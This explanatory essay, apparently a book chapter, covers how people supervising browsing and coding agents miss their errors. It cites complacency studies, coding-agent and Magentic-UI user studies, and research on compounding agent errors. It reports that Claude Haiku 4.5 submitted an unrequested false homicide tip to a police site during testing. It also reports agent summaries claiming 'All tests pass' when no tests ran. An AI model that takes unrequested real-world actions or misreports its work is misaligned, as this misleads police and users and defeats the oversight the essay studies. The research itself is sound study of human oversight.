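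An agent's mistake can go unnoticed for much longer when it involves no payment. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, filling in the form as though it might have information about the case. No user had asked it to do this. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model was in a test where it invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out.

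Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days later. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Until then, the police did not know about the tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

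Inventing a witness account is a different and more troubling kind of error than misreading a price. Comparing it with the egg purchase is useful mainly for showing how the errors were discovered. Both mistakes were recorded almost immediately. Fowler's card company sent him its record within minutes, while the false tip sat in Anthropic's logs and the police website's files for more than two months. The website had marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. This spared them a false lead, but it also removed the most likely way for anyone to discover the error.

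Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form as one of four kinds of unintended behaviour and describes the real-world impact of the known cases as minimal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

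An ordinary user has no monitoring team to search the logs. If an agent enters the wrong travel date on a visa application with a fixed fee, the card alert will still show the correct amount. The user may not discover the mistake until the embassy replies or a border officer reads the visa.

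## After a run of successes: two experiments on missed errors

If an agent makes a mistake without an alert, the user has to find it, often after a long run of successes. Engineers met this problem in control rooms and cockpits decades before browsing agents existed. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that designers automate a process because a computer runs it better than a person, and then ask a person to make sure the computer runs it properly.

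Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, drew on laboratory studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Operators also monitor poorly once the automation has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

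Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. The readings stay steady until the controller can no longer compensate, and by then the operator has little time to act. Bainbridge therefore wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". People also lose the skill to do a job when they no longer do it by hand, so the most successful systems may need the most investment in operator training. Bainbridge argued this without measuring how many failures people miss.

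### Watching gauges in a flight simulator

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, who used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. In the main set-up, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the aircraft's fuel while software watched the gauges for malfunctions. The software missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to catch.

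*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants. Each ten-minute block contained 16 malfunctions, in which the pointer on one of four gauges moved off centre. When the software caught a malfunction, a red light came on and the software corrected it. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

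For half the participants, the software's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block (87.5%) for some of them and nine (56.25%) for the others. For the other half of the participants, reliability alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. On average, the two halves had the same number of missed malfunctions to find.

The groups did about equally well in the first block. After that, people with variable software caught significantly more malfunctions in every block. Their detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant software stayed low. For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched off the software's detection. The constant group then improved but never caught up.

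Within the constant group, whether the software missed two malfunctions per block or seven made no detectable difference. Consistent performance seems to have made people monitor less carefully, even when that performance was poor. The researchers had predicted that constant reliability would have this effect, on the theory that people form a view of a device early on and then stop revising it. But they had not expected the level of reliability to matter so little.

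Participants knew that the software was unreliable and that they had to supervise it, but they had also been told to focus on the joystick and the fuel. When Parasuraman and colleagues had people only watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the software's reliability varied. The problem therefore came from dividing attention between jobs. People using an agent normally do this, because they hand over an errand so that they can do something else.

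### Complacency or a sensible use of attention

Later research mostly supports the link between reliable automation and poor monitoring. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire for measuring how prone people are to complacency, summarises earlier findings that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems and affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, which was not the case in the flight simulator. They still caught fewer than people doing the whole job by hand.

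The word "complacency" is more contentious because it implies that people look less often than they should, which can be judged only against a standard. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* proposes one by assigning a penalty to different ways of dividing attention in a flight simulation. In the model, the best pattern of glances is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation divided their attention inefficiently. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less efficient.

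This objection has some merit, since someone with three jobs has to neglect something. But in the 1992 report, the variable group caught more malfunctions than the constant group and showed no measurable loss in steering or managing fuel. The constant group could probably have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse on the other tasks.

The role of trust is also unclear. Griffiths and colleagues found that people took over from failed automation more slowly when they trusted it more than they usually did. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports an attempt to repeat this result, which found no effect of trust. Asking users how much they trust an agent may therefore reveal little about how well they will handle its mistakes.

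### Code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how people oversee an AI agent that hands back finished work. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, which wrote its code directly into their file. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, or ask the agent questions. Each solution had to pass a set of automatic checks before they could hand it in. The researchers warned them in the instructions that these checks covered only basic functionality.

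The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In another two it failed the checks, and a comment explained what was wrong. In the remaining two it contained a silent defect, an error that the checks did not catch.

One task was to work out what each club member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations. The faulty code ignored refunds, so a member who paid $40 and got it all back would still have a total of $40. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the total should then be zero.

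Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. (There would have been 72, but one participant did not work on the final task.) After each task, they rated how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. They chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale in 34 of the 43 cases (79%) where they had missed the defect.

In the first three tasks, participants were almost as confident when they missed a defect (4.12 on average) as when they fixed one (4.30). Their confidence was also a poor guide to which tasks were hard. Only one of 12 participants fixed a timetable program that wrongly merged back-to-back classes, yet average confidence on that task was 4.08, higher than the 3.83 on a task where half the participants fixed the defect.

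People had a better sense of how thoroughly they had checked. On average, participants rated their own thoroughness at 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they caught. The ratings were useful only for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people who generally claimed to be thorough did not necessarily check more than others.

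Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have been enough to catch the missed defects. Participants who fixed a defect also spent 62% of the task not typing, compared with 43% for the others, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded eye movements and heart rate, but neither reliably predicted who would catch an error.

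### Where the checks fell short

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check of the code beyond the required one. The researchers traced how far each attempt got in the two rounds of three tasks.

| Stage reached | Round 1 (36 cases) | Round 2 (35 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Made an additional check | 33 | 32 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
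| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it | 9 | 17 |

Participants fixed two more defects without a targeted test, one in each round.

The largest loss came between the first two stages. In 23 cases, participants made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. In five others, they had evidence of the defect on their screen but did not realise what it meant.

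Some participants took the automatic checks as proof, despite the warning. One ran the test cases and the required checks and, when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers who supervise coding agents often make the same assumption about code that passes its tests, and treat the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do.

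Another participant asked which requirement the supplied example had left out. The program was supposed to ignore capital letters, but the example had not tested that. The participant tested it, and the code failed.

### The effect of a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues expected participants to check more carefully after a visible failure, but the overall figures showed no such effect. Participants caught about four in ten silent defects both before and after the visible failure in the same round.

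The timing may have mattered, however. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Perhaps a failure makes people alert and a single success relaxes them again.

This is weak evidence. The 11 results came from six people, and three more catches would have raised their rate from 9% to 36%. The tasks also differed in difficulty, with catch rates from 8% to 75%, and were unevenly spread across the two sequences. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for this, but they still call the result suggestive.

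Fading alertness would not fully explain the numbers either. If the effect of a failure had simply worn off, people should have gone back to catching about 39% of defects, or roughly four of 11. They caught only one, so chance or the abilities of those six people probably account for some of the gap.

### Skill and practice

Participants who rated themselves better at Python fixed more of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced programmers 57%. Participants who regularly delegated long tasks to AI agents were not detectably better at catching errors than those who rarely did. Less skilled programmers were not correspondingly less confident, so the people most likely to miss an error had little sense that they needed help.

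Between rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 defects (27.8%) in the first round and 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. They were no more likely to make an additional check in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they more often understood the results. One participant, surprised to have failed a task that had seemed to go well, concluded that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly afterwards.

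The improvement may have come from the feedback or from the practice participants had gained over three tasks. The study had no group without feedback, so it can't separate the two. Confidence on the silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. Learning that they had been wrong seems to have improved how people checked without making them less sure of the result. Most users of browsing agents never get such feedback.

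### Choosing not to check, and forgetting to

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its output without looking closely. Some had done so on purpose, because the work was unimportant or because they were in a hurry and would accept lower quality. One called the habit "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness.

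Other interviewees had not noticed at the time. "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly," one said of busy periods. Another noticed only when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it".

Deliberately skipping a check can be the right decision when the stakes are small, but a user who forgets to check hasn't considered the stakes. An observer can't tell these two users apart, and the one who chose not to check would learn nothing new from a warning that AI makes mistakes.

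A run of successes can turn a deliberate choice to trust an AI into a habit. One interviewee described examining an AI's work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The interviewee's estimate of the error rate may have been reasonable at the time, but it could become outdated without their noticing if the tasks got harder.

Staying involved did not always help. Interviewees described long exchanges in which they typed little more than "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Some approved commands without examining them, which is hardly safer than automatic approval. Others started an agent and left it alone, including one who watched YouTube while it worked.

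These accounts probably understate how often people forget to check, since interviewees could describe only the lapses they had later discovered.

### From code to web pages

A booking confirmation can mislead a traveller much as the automatic checks misled programmers, because it proves only that a booking exists. Asking the agent "Is everything correct?" is like the generic checks that participants made in 23 of the coding cases.

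A check that catches fewer mistakes is worth making only if the agent is wrong more often. In the earlier example of a $50 errand, a $2 check that catches 80% of mistakes pays for itself if the agent is wrong more than 5% of the time. If the check catches only 39%, as in the coding study, the error rate has to be above about 10%. Participants who produced evidence of a defect fixed it in 26 of 35 cases, or 74%, and a check with that success rate would bring the threshold back to a little over 5%. A user may therefore gain more from a better check than from checking more often.

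A web answer is often harder to test than code. A programmer can make up an input with a known correct result and run the program in seconds, as with the equal charge and refund. To check a hotel price, the user has to find another source, which may contain the same mistake, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues.

In other ways, web errands are easier to check. Comparing two dates takes no training, whereas beginners in the coding study may not have recognised the defect even when they read the faulty line. Knowledge still helps with web errands, as when Fowler recognised that a $13 internet plan was far too cheap, but most people know more about their own travel plans than a novice knows about Python. Even so, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that people reviewing an agent's web tasks also missed small but important errors.

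The 39% catch rate could be higher or lower than the rate in everyday use. Participants had unusually good reason to be suspicious, because the agent got four of their six tasks wrong. The task order also meant they never saw more than two apparently successful results in a row, while a shopper might see fifty. If long runs of success dull attention, as Bainbridge expected, real users will miss more errors. But one participant said the tasks did not deserve much effort because they "felt low stakes", so someone spending $2,000 might check more carefully.

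The flight simulator also differs from browsing in its time pressure. Participants had ten seconds to catch each malfunction while steering an aircraft, whereas someone who returns to a finished hotel booking can read it at leisure.

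## Microsoft's Magentic-UI studies: people who check and still miss the error

Many browsing agents also give users a trace they can use to check the finished task. In three studies published in February 2026, each with 12 participants, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested how much this helps. The participants checked, often for several minutes, but still accepted many wrong answers.

All three studies used Magentic-UI, a browsing agent from Microsoft Research. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes it as an open-source prototype for studying how people supervise agents. Besides browsing, it can run code and handle files. Users can edit its plan before it starts and take over its browser during the run, and it has to ask before doing anything irreversible.

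Magentic-UI shows its trace in two panels. One lists the steps of the plan, with a description of every action and a short summary of each group of actions. The other shows the live browser while the agent works and keeps screenshots. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot, so a user who doubts a price can look for the page it came from. At the end, the agent adds its final answer and a summary of how it got there.

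### Three errands at once

The first study looked at how people use the current version of this trace. The participants worked for a large technology firm and were familiar with AI agents but had never used Magentic-UI. In a one-hour session, each participant ran three tasks at the same time: adding a Hawaiian pizza to a restaurant's online cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

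Participants could change the plan, step in or try again, so the results describe a person and an agent working together. Excluding runs that hit technical problems or ran out of time, they got 1 of 9 attempts wrong on the pizza task, 5 of 10 on the recipe task and 10 of 12 on the aquarium task. The researchers had picked tasks that sometimes caused errors, so ordinary users would probably see lower error rates. But the researchers also graded generously and accepted the agent's default choices unless the participant had asked for something else.

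In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the trace that the cart held three items and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. With the recipes, the agent usually failed because it didn't scroll down to the examples in the appetiser section, although the section's heading was visible.

Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the trace only when something in the answer seemed unlikely. They found the trace long and repetitive, and one said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back". Some had doubts but did not follow them up. One participant said "I'm just gonna trust it" after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

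### One guessed ticket price

The aquarium task involved a family of two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old who visit four times a year. The agent needed the prices of each day ticket and the passes. In six of the 12 completed runs, it couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer.

With *a* for an adult day ticket, *y* for a youth day ticket and *m* for the annual passes, and assuming that the two-year-old gets in free, the calculation is

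saving = 4 × (2*a* + *y*) − *m*

The prices below are invented. An adult ticket costs $40, a youth ticket costs $30, and the agent guesses $20 for the youth ticket.

| | Correct youth price | Guessed youth price |
|---|---|---|
| Youth ticket | $30 | $20 |
| Day tickets for one visit | $110 | $100 |
| Day tickets for four visits | $440 | $400 |
| Saving if the passes cost $300 | $140 | $100 |
| Saving if the passes cost $410 | $30 | −$10 |

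The guessed youth price is $10 too low, which adds up to a $40 error over four visits. The youth price is off by a third and the cost of four visits by only 9%, but the saving from buying passes for $300 is off by 29%, because subtracting the price of the passes leaves a smaller amount with the same $40 error. If the passes cost $410 instead, the error would reverse the advice, and the family would skip passes that save it $30.

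Every figure in the right-hand column looks plausible and the arithmetic is correct, so redoing the multiplication would give the same wrong saving. To catch the error, a user has to check where the $20 came from.

The real task contained other hidden choices. The aquarium's prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, another the highest price and the third only weekend prices. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents had separate prices. Two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. Both asked for resident prices, but the agent failed to supply them.

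Two mistakes can also cancel out. In the invented example, suppose residents pay $5 less for each adult ticket. Ignoring the discount would overstate the saving by $40, and the guessed youth price understates it by the same amount. The agent would then report the right saving from two wrong inputs, but its answer would be wrong if the family changed the number of adults.

### Three shorter versions of the trace

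Because participants found the trace too long, the second study tested three ways of summarising it. A *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A *citation* summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that linked to the relevant screenshots.

The last design, a *specification*, listed requirements and assumptions. A requirement is a condition that the answer must meet and that someone can write down before the run. For example, if the user wants a train on Friday, the agent has to search for Friday trains. An assumption is a choice the agent makes during the run that affects the result and is hard to foresee, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

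Twelve people took part, eight of them from the first study. They reviewed finished runs of an agent powered by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could mark each result as correct, incorrect, or lacking enough information to tell. Each design had its own three questions, two of which the agent had answered incorrectly.

| Summary | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time per question |
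|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The accuracy figures for wrong answers come from 23 judgements per design. Participants got 9, 12 and 15 right, so six judgements separate the best design from the worst. The questions also differed between designs, so the one that listed requirements and assumptions may have had easier questions. The scoring slightly favoured the design with citations, because "insufficient information" counted as correct for both of its wrong answers but for only one of the two in each of the other designs.

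Time could also explain part of the difference. People spent over two minutes longer on questions with the list and went back to the original trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations. One participant found the list "not intuitive at all" and mainly checked the full trace instead.

Before each question, participants estimated how long the task would take them by hand. For questions with the list, they estimated about seven minutes on average, but checking the agent's answer took almost nine. The comparison is rough, because the checking time included thinking aloud and typing answers, and the longest estimate participants could choose was "10+" minutes. Still, a user who spends nine minutes checking a task they could do in seven has gained little from the agent.

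### Why a sensible process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." Others pointed to the evidence on the screen, including one who said the summary showed "supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of".

A flowchart makes it easy to spot a missing step. One participant correctly rejected an answer about family hikes because the agent had never checked whether the people recommending a trail had children. But a box labelled "read the reviews" looks the same whether the agent read them well or badly. Most of the small errors in these studies were in how the agent carried out a step, which the flowchart didn't show.

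Reasonable-looking steps are also weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong runs usually have them too. Suppose an agent is right 70% of the time, and its steps look reasonable in 95% of its correct runs and 85% of its wrong ones. Seeing reasonable steps should then raise a user's estimate that the answer is right from 70% to about 72%, which is far too small a change to move someone from doubtful to convinced.

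Scientists who use agents for research run into the same problem. In interviews reported in *Atlas* (2026), one researcher confirmed that an agent had followed the intended plan, but later found an execution error that had affected the result.

Experiments with AI answers in general also suggest that people agree more when they see the reasoning, whether or not they should. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants knew that the AI lacked crucial information. They agreed with it 77.3% of the time when they saw only its answer, 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that trust depended mostly on whether people agreed with the model's answer, even when its reasoning contained errors.

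*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured what share of the answers people judged correct were wrong. The share was 41.9% when people saw the model's reasoning, and lowest when they saw the points for and against the answer. This gives some support to listing an agent's assumptions, since an assumption is often a reason to doubt the result.

### The redesigned interface

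For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item scrolled the trace to the relevant text and highlighted the matching part of a screenshot.

Twelve new participants from a large technology firm each judged eight finished runs, four in the old interface and four in the new. OpenAI's GPT-5 powered the runs this time, and half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per answer. The researchers balanced the order of the interfaces and the tasks paired with them, which they had not done with the three summaries.

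The table gives the main results, with the size of each difference as Hedges' *g*. *g* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' *g* (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
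| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence in all judgements, out of 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 | 0.56 (−1.19 to 2.51) |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

The small gain in accuracy came from correct answers, because participants rejected two of them with the old interface and none with the new one. The new interface did not help participants catch more errors, since the published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface.

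Users' confidence became a less useful warning of error. With the old interface, people rated their confidence at 5.05 when they rightly accepted an answer and 3.64 when they wrongly accepted one, so a hesitant user had some reason to look again. With the new interface, the ratings were 4.71 and 4.82, so people were about as sure of their mistakes as of their correct acceptances, much like the programmers who missed coding defects.

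All of these estimates are very uncertain. The interval for accuracy includes both a moderate loss and a large gain, so the redesign could help or harm. The interval for the time saved includes zero. Only the interval for confidence in missed errors excludes zero, and it barely does. That result is based on 11 missed errors with each interface, and with several comparisons in one small study, one of them could reach this level by chance.

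The green ticks may plausibly have caused the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the lists by hand but based them on the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the list showed a tick. A participant who accepted a wrong answer could therefore cite the ticks as evidence that it was right. One participant complained that the ticks made the system look "100% confident".

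Participants also tended to check the easiest parts. Nine of the 12 checked things like arithmetic, where right and wrong are clear, and some missed an error elsewhere. One task was to work out how much four adults and a student would save with annual passes to the Philadelphia Museum of Art if they visited five times. The agent answered $195, but the correct answer was $265. If the mistake was in a price or the choice of pass, checking the arithmetic would not have caught it.

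Catching 13 of 24 errors is a catch rate of 54%. At that rate, the $2 check on a $50 errand breaks even when the error rate is about 7.4%. Participants worked about 5% faster overall with the new interface, which would lower the break-even error rate only to 7.0%.

The catch rate might be lower in everyday use. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort at home, especially when little was at stake. All of them had experience with agents, and less experienced users may find the trace harder to follow. Participants doing the task themselves may also have hidden a difference between the interfaces.

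### What a trace leaves out

Every participant who tried the redesigned interface thought, on at least one task, that the agent had not been thorough enough. Some wondered whether it had overlooked better sources. A trace can show that a price matches the page the agent visited, but it contains nothing about the pages the agent never opened. One participant said, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong."

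When an agent reports that no gym near a park offers early classes, the user needs to know whether it checked the timetables or didn't find them. A flowchart of the search can look the same in both cases. The redesigned interface uses a yellow question mark to distinguish "not found" from "contradicted". A participant in the second study had already ranked the list first because it showed what the agent seemed unable to find.

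Assumptions are the hardest to see because they often follow from a website's layout. The agent consistently assumed that the user lived in Washington State when it looked at the Seattle Children's Museum, which put all its prices on one page. It consistently assumed that the user did not when it looked at the aquarium, which required visitors to tick a box to claim residency. A Seattle resident who asked about both could get one answer for a resident and one for a visitor, without either answer mentioning the assumption.

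Participants liked it when the agent asked questions, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues expect that asking about every choice would burden users too much. Listing the choices afterwards avoids interrupting users, but the list needs to be complete. Two participants became suspicious when it contained few or no assumptions. This was sensible, because a short list can mean either that the task was simple or that the agent left assumptions out.

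Links and full logs can also make an agent's answer hard to check. If an agent filters apartments by location and sorts them by price, a link to the site may open the page without either setting. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, point out that the user then has to repeat the search to check the result. They also reviewed 96 recorded browsing runs by hand. The average run had about 12 steps, and only three contained evidence for the answer, so users checking a full log have to search through a lot of scrolling and failed attempts.

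An agent's final report leaves out most of its actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' reports with automatic logs of their actions in 5,115 sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the actions. Most of these omissions are unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and few users would want to read about all of them. But some reports included claims that the log didn't support, such as "All tests pass" in a session where the agent had run no tests.

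When an agent followed its plan, its report matched what it had done. The further it departed from the plan, the more the order of steps in its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the actual work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could detect this only roughly because they used broad categories such as reading and writing. Web errands may also differ from coding. Still, a user who finds that a report matches the plan has learned little about what the agent did.

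An incomplete report isn't a sign of trouble, either. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of actions missing from the reports was only about 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Can software write the list?

The Microsoft researchers wrote their requirements and assumptions by hand, but a product would have to generate them. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested how well AI models find an agent's unstated decisions in coding work. In one part, a model read the record of a real session up to the point where the user objected, and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention.

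The best of eight models scored 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision. Sorting the record into a graph of linked actions and evidence helped most models a little; Claude Sonnet 5, for example, went from 0.38 to 0.48. An automatic list of this quality would still be a useful starting point, but it would be risky to take an empty list to mean that the agent assumed nothing.

People don't reliably find these decisions either. All 12 researchers interviewed for *Atlas* had trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that the agent had limited a sample to 20 items instead of 2,000.

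### Later tests of other designs

Zhang and colleagues built a tool that finds the web pages an agent's answer is based on and reopens them as live pages, with the agent's searches and filters still in place and the relevant parts highlighted. In one example, the agent had searched for the cheapest student apartment in Highland Park instead of Detroit. A user who notices the wrong city in the search box can correct it there and see the new result.

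The lists in the Microsoft studies weren't selected automatically, but here a language model chose the pages, and about 80% of its choices matched those of human annotators. The tool can also expose an answer that has no source. If an agent names a wheelchair-accessible bar from memory, for example, there are no pages to show. But the tool leaves out searches that the agent abandoned, so users may not learn what it failed to find.

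Fourteen people worked on eight tasks, half of which the agent had got wrong, and had to submit the correct answers themselves. They used the tool for half the tasks and an ordinary chat window with source links for the other half. Both included the step-by-step trace. Correct answers took them an average of 130 seconds with the tool and 168 seconds without it.

Participants' accuracy was 82% with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, their accuracy was 68% with the tool (19 of 28 attempts) and 61% without it (17 of 28). Average confidence rose much more clearly with the tool, from 4.82 to 6.05 out of 7. That average covers all answers, so it doesn't show whether people became surer of their mistakes. Some participants checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted its answer without considering whether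 those steps were right.

A 16-person test of a spreadsheet agent had a similar outcome. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people who could follow and steer the agent's steps found 2.12 problems per session, compared with 1.75 for those using an ordinary version, but success rates were nearly the same, at 53% and 50%.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these later studies, with 48 participants on live websites. The form of supervision had a more reliable effect on how often people faced a problematic action than on how well they corrected one they could see.

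## 2,518 recorded agent runs: how one wrong step leads to the next

People who review a finished run often miss its mistakes, so a lot depends on how many mistakes the run contains and how far they have spread. The simplest estimate treats each step as a separate chance to go wrong. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and the task needs *n* steps, the run succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. (In the rule for when a check pays, *p* was the chance that a finished output is wrong. Here it is the chance that one step is right.)

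An agent that gets 99% of its steps right completes a 50-step task only 60.5% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Even short errands can take more steps than users expect. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) count at least eight actions for finding and buying wireless headphones under $200, from the search to the checkout. An agent would complete eight actions without error 92% of the time at 99% accuracy per step, and 66% of the time at 95%.

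Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find how long a task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *pⁿ* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives the number of steps, *H*:

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

| Steps the agent gets right | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | about 14 steps | about 2 steps |
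| 99% | about 69 steps | about 10 steps |
| 99.9% | about 693 steps | about 105 steps |

Raising an agent's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% lets it manage tasks ten times as long, though the improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore make AI progress look slower than it is. The last column matters more to someone delegating errands. A user who wants nine errands in ten to come out right can trust an agent with 99% accuracy per step only with errands of about ten steps.

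The formula assumes that every step has the same chance of being right, whatever happened before it, and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption is true of real agents.

### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make a mistake within 15 turns. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would not have reached that point until turn 69.

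The models became less accurate over the conversation, and its growing length alone could have been the cause. To test this, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more new mistakes they made, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Language models learn to continue text in a likely way, and after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is likely.

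Newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not have this weakness. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong, possibly because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

In a separate test, models had to add up a long list in one go. GPT-5 managed 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If the *pⁿ* model held, GPT-5 would have made about one error in 9,750 steps. Both models date from 2025, and adding numbers is much easier than using a website, so these figures are weak evidence about browsing, but they show that a task's length alone isn't enough to make a reasoning model fail.

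But reasoning doesn't stop a model from carrying an earlier mistake forward. The researchers counted an addition as correct if it was right given the total the model already had, even if that total was wrong. If the total is 310 when it should be 300, and the next number is 25, a model that answers 335 has added correctly, but the answer should be 325. The agent in the Magentic-UI study's aquarium task made this kind of error when it guessed a ticket price and then did correct arithmetic with it. An agent writing a research report can also go wrong by building on an early false claim.

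Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs that another team had annotated. They judged that about 33% of the failures on WebShop, a simulated online shop, resembled it. In one, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. The figure is a rough estimate based on the other team's annotations, and an agent can get stuck in a loop for other reasons, such as having no other approach to try.

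### Labelling every step

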